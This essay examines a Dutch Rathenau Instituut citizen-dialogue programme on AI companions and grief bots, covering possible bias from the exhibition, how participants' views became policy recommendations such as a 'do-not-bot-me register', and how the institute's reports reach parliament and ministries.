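### Did the exhibition steer opinions?

Some of the participants' worries may have come from the exhibition, but the Rathenau Instituut had good reasons to use fiction. It wanted to put participants on a more equal footing, and it expected that experiencing a technology's possible social effects would encourage them to share their own stories. Fiction also let them consider products that don't exist yet, which is hard to avoid in a programme about the next ten to fifteen years. A purely factual exhibition would not have been neutral either if much of the material on AI companions came from the companies that sell them.

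On the other hand, a drama usually needs something to go wrong, and a gripping clip can make one outcome seem much more likely than it is. This is especially concerning here because the project's main findings include a widespread feeling that things are heading in the wrong direction.

The influence probably differed by subject. In the friendship example, dark fiction is not the most likely influence. Participants saw Friend's own advertising and the stories of Replika users, and the *Black Mirror* clip shown there was not about artificial friends. *Her* was among the exhibits on love, and the friendship stands were the same in both cities. Fiction is more likely to have influenced the discussions of parental surveillance, because the family tables saw a clip on exactly that subject and the report contains many worries about it. But several remarks about location tracking came from parents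 and pupils who use it themselves, and some of those remarks were positive.

The difference between the panels offered a limited way to test whether the exhibits steered the discussions. At the love tables, for example, only the Rotterdam panel saw the catalogue of intimacy products. *KLIK* contains a catalogue of this kind, with labels showing which products are real, in development or invented. One invented product, a pair of glasses that shows a partner's mood as a coloured glow, is odd but not especially gloomy. If the notes from the love tables in the two cities differed clearly in tone, the exhibits could be one reason, though the people and the provinces differed too. The published findings combine the two panels, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

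Participants may have commented on this on the evaluation card, which was laid out like a bingo sheet, with statements about the day that followed the OECD's guidelines for evaluating deliberative processes. Participants marked the statements that applied and could add remarks on the back. They received a farewell gift when they handed in the card, which may have made their answers more polite but probably also meant that most people returned it. The method paper gives no results, and none seem to have been published elsewhere. The results would be worth publishing, especially any remarks from people who felt that the day had pushed them in a particular direction.

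### Comparison with other Dutch consultations

A sense of powerlessness also came up in the institute's earlier conversations with pupils in Amsterdam, which involved no exhibition of dystopian films. This suggests that *Black Mirror* did not create the feeling on its own.

In *Digitaal vervlochten maar ook verbonden* (2025; roughly, "digitally intertwined but also connected"), the Sociaal en Cultureel Planbureau (SCP), a Dutch government institute for social research, explores how digitalisation may affect social cohesion. It worked with Stichting Toekomstbeeld der Techniek, a foundation that studies future technological trends, and held scenario workshops with both citizens and experts, which was new for the SCP. The Rathenau Instituut's panels began with values and involved experts mainly in the exhibition and in reviewing the draft, whereas the SCP included experts as participants.

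The two institutes agree that the government should think further ahead about how digitalisation affects relations between people. The SCP calls for joint policy across ministries and for the involvement of citizens and companies, and the Rathenau Instituut also wants policymakers to look beyond the technology itself. This agreement shows what the two groups of researchers think, but it is much weaker evidence that the citizens they consulted think alike.

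The studies are not fully independent either. *Bijlagen digitaal vervlochten*, the appendices to SCP's study, lists Marit de Jong, a researcher at the Rathenau Instituut, among the participants in the expert workshop in November 2023, a year before the Groningen panel. She later co-wrote the report and the method paper on that panel. Officials from the interior ministry also attended the workshop. This is not improper in a small country where the same people work on the same subject, but similar conclusions may partly reflect ideas the researchers share.

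## How the findings reach ministers and parliament

After the analysis, the researchers had to work out what the discussions meant for government policy. Participants had already talked about who should act. Some thought citizens should make more time for their friends, or learn to program so that they understood the technology better. But participants talked most about the government. They wanted it to regulate companies more strictly and give innovation a clearer direction. They also criticised policymakers for presenting AI as the answer to social problems without considering the new problems it causes.

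### Three lines of policy

In the last chapter of *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?*, the Rathenau Instituut proposes three lines of policy. One continues the current approach of better design, clearer law and stronger supervision. Under this approach, people may choose an AI companion as long as it handles their data carefully, doesn't mislead them and gives reliable advice. The institute sees gaps in the law on intimate data, simulations of real people, manipulation, and bad advice to vulnerable users. It cites research for the Mozilla Foundation that found an average of more than 2,600 trackers in romantic chatbots. The Dutch data protection authority had warned about chatbots and mental health, but it had not yet investigated how much data they collect.

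The authors also want to limit the sale of intimate relationships, with rules for systems whose whole purpose is a relationship between a person and a machine. They do not draft such rules. They think politicians should decide how far companies may go in marketing love, friendship and grief.

The remaining line is support for human contact, because even a private and reliable AI companion may replace contact with people. The report therefore recommends that the government look at society as well as technology. The government could issue guidance like the existing Dutch guideline on healthy screen use, which sets norms by age, and it could tackle the loneliness and pressure to perform that make a companion attractive. That would involve the ministries of social affairs and health, and the municipalities. The report acknowledges that these ideas are less developed and describes itself as a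 starting point.

Ministers can do less with the newer policy lines. A regulator can open an investigation next month, but a call to "strengthen the social fabric" gives an official little to draft. That call does stay close to what participants said, including one who asked whether chatbots were really what the country should spend money on if it wanted to solve loneliness. The policy lines can also conflict. An adult who wants an AI partner and understands the risks has a good case under the current approach, but a poor one if parliament restricts the sale of intimacy. The paper accepts that dignity can sometimes override individual choice, but does not settle this case.

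### From objections to grief bots to a register

The recommendation on grief bots can be traced from a discussion table in Groningen to the law. A participant there said "this far and no further", and the others at the table agreed. They wanted the government to act against companies that exploit people in mourning, developers to follow medical guidelines, and people to use grief bots only under professional supervision.

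People who prepare their own simulation with HereAfter AI know what they are agreeing to. Other participants wondered about people who leave messages on social media without thinking of a simulation. They asked whether relatives would decide if such a person "lived on", or whether a company could simply offer a copy. Participants wanted to decide for themselves, for instance by having their data destroyed straight after death.

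Not everyone agreed. One person was happy to leave the decision to relatives. Some thought others should be free to use a grief bot if it helped them, and some liked the idea of recording a speech and a hologram for their own funeral. People objected mainly to simulation without consent, profit from grief, and bots that take the dead person's place for years.

The authors turned these objections into policy as follows.

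| Issue | What participants said | What the authors added |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Simulating someone without permission is disrespectful to the dead and their relatives | A "right to digital mortality" |
| Control | People should settle in advance what happens to their data | A rule of "no, unless" for simulations after death |
| Profit | Grief must not become a business model | A legal argument from collective human dignity |
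| Safety | Grief bots need medical guidelines and professional supervision | The point that this goes further than the EU's AI Act |

The right to digital mortality means that people can choose to disappear from digital life when they die. The findings chapter introduces the phrase with "in other words", after describing participants' wish for control, so the wording appears not to be the participants' own. The summary, however, presents this right as something the participants want. Going from a wish for control to a right is a small step, but a right also binds other people. Someone who says "I want to decide about my data" may not have considered a widow who would find comfort in a simulation of her spouse.

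According to the policy chapter, many participants liked the idea of a "data codicil" or "do-not-bot-me register", in which people record whether anyone may simulate them after death. The findings chapter does not mention the register, so readers cannot tell who came up with the idea or what objections people raised. The default is also unclear. The name suggests that people would have to sign up to refuse, whereas "no, unless" means that a company would need permission. The many people who would never register could be simulated under the first rule but not under the second. Participants' objection to simulation without consent fits "no, unless" better. Neither version would do much about private use. In some local sessions, participants watched a video about a woman who had built a chatbot of her dead best friend herself, and she would have been unlikely to check a register first.

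Dutch privacy law is not designed to protect the dead. Some legal scholars think relatives could use the European right to be forgotten to have a grief bot removed, and a Dutch bill aimed mainly at performers would let people and their surviving relatives forbid deepfakes. According to the Rathenau Instituut, the government nevertheless considered it too early for further legal privacy protection for the dead. The institute cites a parliamentary paper of November 2025 for this, so the government was not responding to the institute's report. The institute counters that participants want the government to act in time. This shows demand for protection, but whether a law is premature also depends on how many people use grief bots, for which the report gives no Dutch figures, and on how well existing rules work.

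Their most ambitious addition is the argument, based on collective dignity, that social relationships deserve the same level of protection as the body because companies are now turning love, friendship and grief into merchandise. It draws on the work of the legal scholar Britta van Beers. In law, human dignity protects people's freedom to run their own lives, but it also protects human beings as such, and can therefore justify limiting someone's choices to prevent exploitation or dehumanisation. Biomedical law already uses dignity in this way to stop people from making a business of human body material.

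The comparison needs a reason why a paid simulation is worse than paid human help, since undertakers and therapists also earn money from grief and few people find that degrading. Participants gave part of an answer when they said that a machine has no feelings and that a company's interests shape its replies. But they did not all object to profit as such. One panel member, speaking about digital support in general, had no problem with people making money from it "within acceptable limits". The argument is probably stronger for grief bots, which use the voice and likeness of a real person who can no longer object, than for invented companions, which copy nobody in particular.

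### Routes to parliament

Few members of parliament will read a report of more than fifty pages, so the institute also sends them shorter Messages to Parliament, each timed for a particular debate. The Rathenau Instituut's *Van 'klantreis' naar mensenrechten* (2025), for example, gave members five recommendations for a debate on the national digitalisation strategy on 29 September 2025. It described the strategy as a good foundation but called on the government to put human rights first, consider the social effects of technology earlier and reduce its dependence on large technology companies.

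The Rathenau Instituut submitted a position paper for a parliamentary round table on the government's digital sovereignty and then answered questions from members of several parties. In its *Kennismaking Commissie Digitale Zaken* (2023), an introduction for the House committee on digital affairs, it also offered more informal contact: presentations to parliamentary parties, conversations with individual members, and help for rapporteurs, the members who look into a subject on a committee's behalf. Such conversations may well be influential, but there is little public record of them.

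Parliament can also request a study. In September 2025, the committee on digital affairs proposed one on recommendation algorithms and election interference, and the Presidium, which runs the House's affairs, asked the House to approve it. After the October election, the institute reported that outsiders could hardly establish whether coordinated interference had occurred without the platforms' internal data. It suggested that members ask the platforms to publish their own evaluations of the election. A committee that requests a study is a ready audience for the findings, but it also determines much of the research question.

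A parliamentary committee can ask for the government's response to a report even if it did not request the study. The Tweede Kamer's *Aanbieding rapport 'Online vertrouwen' van Rathenau Instituut* (2025) is a short letter making such a request. The education committee received the institute's report on 6 June 2025, decided on 3 July to ask for a government response, and forwarded the request the next day.

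### An answer to "De prijs van gratis internet"

*De prijs van gratis internet* ("The price of free internet") responds to a request from the House, whose members had asked how companies track people online and how this affects privacy, autonomy and security. The institute published the report on 18 June 2025, and two weeks later the committee on digital affairs asked the cabinet for a response, according to the interior ministry's *Kabinetsreactie Rathenau Rapport 'De prijs van gratis internet'* (2025), an internal decision note that the ministry made public. In an October debate on children's rights online, the state secretary promised to reply before the Christmas recess.

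The reply came on 19 December, six months after publication. The institute had described three options: improve protection within the present system, replace personalised advertisements with ones matched to a website's content, or have users pay for services. The institute urged the government to consider the last two options seriously because the present system had not brought structural change.

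In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Kabinetsreactie rapport 'De prijs van gratis internet' Rathenau Instituut* (2025), state secretary Eddie van Marum agreed that tracking carries risks for individuals and society but adopted neither alternative. Both would require a ban or limit on personalised advertising, which could hurt small businesses and put more websites behind paywalls. Van Marum wanted further research and European cooperation, because the Netherlands could not make such a change alone. In the meantime, he would look for better ways to inform citizens and organise dialogues to raise awareness. The letter also lists €500,000 for extra supervision of cookies and tracking from 2024 to 2026, but the ministry had made that money available before the report appeared.

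This answer goes through the options and gives reasons, but it changes little. The Rathenau Instituut's annual report quotes the state secretary as taking the concerns seriously, then replaces the rest of the sentence with an ellipsis. The omitted part promises only to raise cookie policy at European level and explore possible changes to it.

### The response to the dialogue report

A web search found no government reply, parliamentary debate or motion about the dialogue report between June and early December 2026. Without a full search of the parliamentary records, it could have missed a committee decision or a remark in a letter on another subject. A lack of response would not be remarkable yet, because the reply to the tracking report took six months even though the House had requested it almost immediately.

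On 2 July 2026, interior minister Pieter Heerma wrote to the House about citizens' influence on government. His letter, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Voortgangsbrief over meedoen in democratie en samenleving* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue programme nor its report, although his ministry had requested the programme. The letter is about participation, not digital policy, so the omission may mean very little.

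It does describe how the government treated the national citizens' assembly on climate. On 29 May, the government handed its response to the participants and immediately adopted half of their proposals. The people who spent a Saturday discussing grief bots seem not to have been promised a response. They were not asked to agree on a list of proposals, but the ministry could still have committed to answering the institute's recommendations by a fixed date. A House committee could also ask for a reply now.

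### Independence from the ministry

A ministry that requests a study has a reason to read it, but it can also use the results without explaining publicly what it accepts or rejects. The arrangement also raises a question about independence, especially because an interior ministry official sits on the programme's advisory committee. The official can tell researchers which recommendations are practical and which are already under discussion, but the researchers may start to avoid recommendations that the ministry would find awkward.

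The published report argues that government policy pays too little attention to AI companions, disagrees with the government about protection for the dead, and includes participants' criticism of policymakers. Any outside influence is therefore more likely to have affected the choice of questions than the conclusions. The Rathenau Instituut describes the programme's purpose as contributing to policy that anticipates new digital technology, which more or less assumes that the government should steer that technology. Most participants seem to have agreed, but a programme with this purpose will naturally produce more ideas for policy than reasons not to intervene. If the institute published the ministry's original request and the advisory committee's comments, outsiders could check how much either had shaped the work.

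### Old discussions, recent policy

The panels took place 16 to 19 months before publication. This delay matters most for participants' complaint that chatbots only tell users what they want to hear, because how much chatbots do this depends on their developers. The authors mention that OpenAI made changes after reports of suicides following long conversations with chatbots. Attitudes may also shift as AI companions become more common.

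The policy chapter covers events that came after the discussions, including a provisional European finding against TikTok's addictive design in February 2026 and an Amsterdam court's ban on the undressing function of the chatbot Grok in late March. Participants could not have had either in mind, but readers who turn straight to the recommendations could easily assume that they had. A short questionnaire to the 96 panel members in early 2026 would have shown whether they still held the same views.

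The Rathenau Instituut approached ministers before it published the dialogue report. In *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland*, a note for the incoming Jetten cabinet, it asked for extra legal protection and stricter conditions for chatbots that simulate human relationships, and for government action on the social conditions in which AI companions thrive. Four of the five people who wrote the dialogue report also worked on this note, so the delay in publication did less harm than one would expect from the dates. But it also means that the institute had written at least part of its policy message before the public could read the findings. The note draws on the institute's recent research in general, so it is hard to say how much of that message came from the citizens.

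### Tracing influence

In 2023, the education minister set up an outside committee, the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut, to assess the institute's impact, quality, vitality and efficiency. Its report, *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022*, was meant to hold the institute to account and help it improve. The committee judged the institute very positively. In a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap quoted its finding of "significant impact" on politics, science and society. An internal note from the ministry (2023) lists further strengthening this impact at the top of the committee's recommendations.

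The evaluation is encouraging, but it is not evidence about the dialogue programme, which began only in 2024. The institute also wrote the evaluation protocol itself, at the ministry's request, which gave it a say in how others would measure its success. It did consult foreign sister organisations and the WRR, the government's scientific council, and an unusual organisation may well need its own criteria. The preceding evaluation, which the Rathenau Instituut (2023) has put online in English, was slightly less positive. Its committee saw clear growth in the institute's political visibility and impact since 2015 but "a lot of scope for further growth", and advised closer contact with members of parliament across the political spectrum.

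After the 2023 evaluation, the institute replaced its single programme council with the sounding-board groups. It also introduced a quality review every two years, in which outside researchers and people who use its work assess a selection of its products. The first review was due in early 2026. Including users is a good idea, particularly if they say what they did differently after reading a report, as well as whether they found it useful.

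Some of the institute's examples of its influence are easier for outsiders to check than others. The board reports that members of parliament often used the institute's contributions on embryo research in debates, which anyone can check in the transcripts. It also believes that the institute's advice on radioactive waste helped change policy, but this is harder to establish because ministers hear from many advisers at once. Any influence on policy about AI companions will also be hard to establish, because the data protection authority and several researchers have warned about them too.

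Grief bots are a fairly good test of the dialogues' influence because the government is already on record as saying that legal protection for the dead is premature. If a minister drops that view and cites the dialogues as a reason, the institute can fairly claim some of the credit. If the change follows a scandal or a new European law, it will be much harder to tell whether the discussions in Groningen and Rotterdam made any difference.
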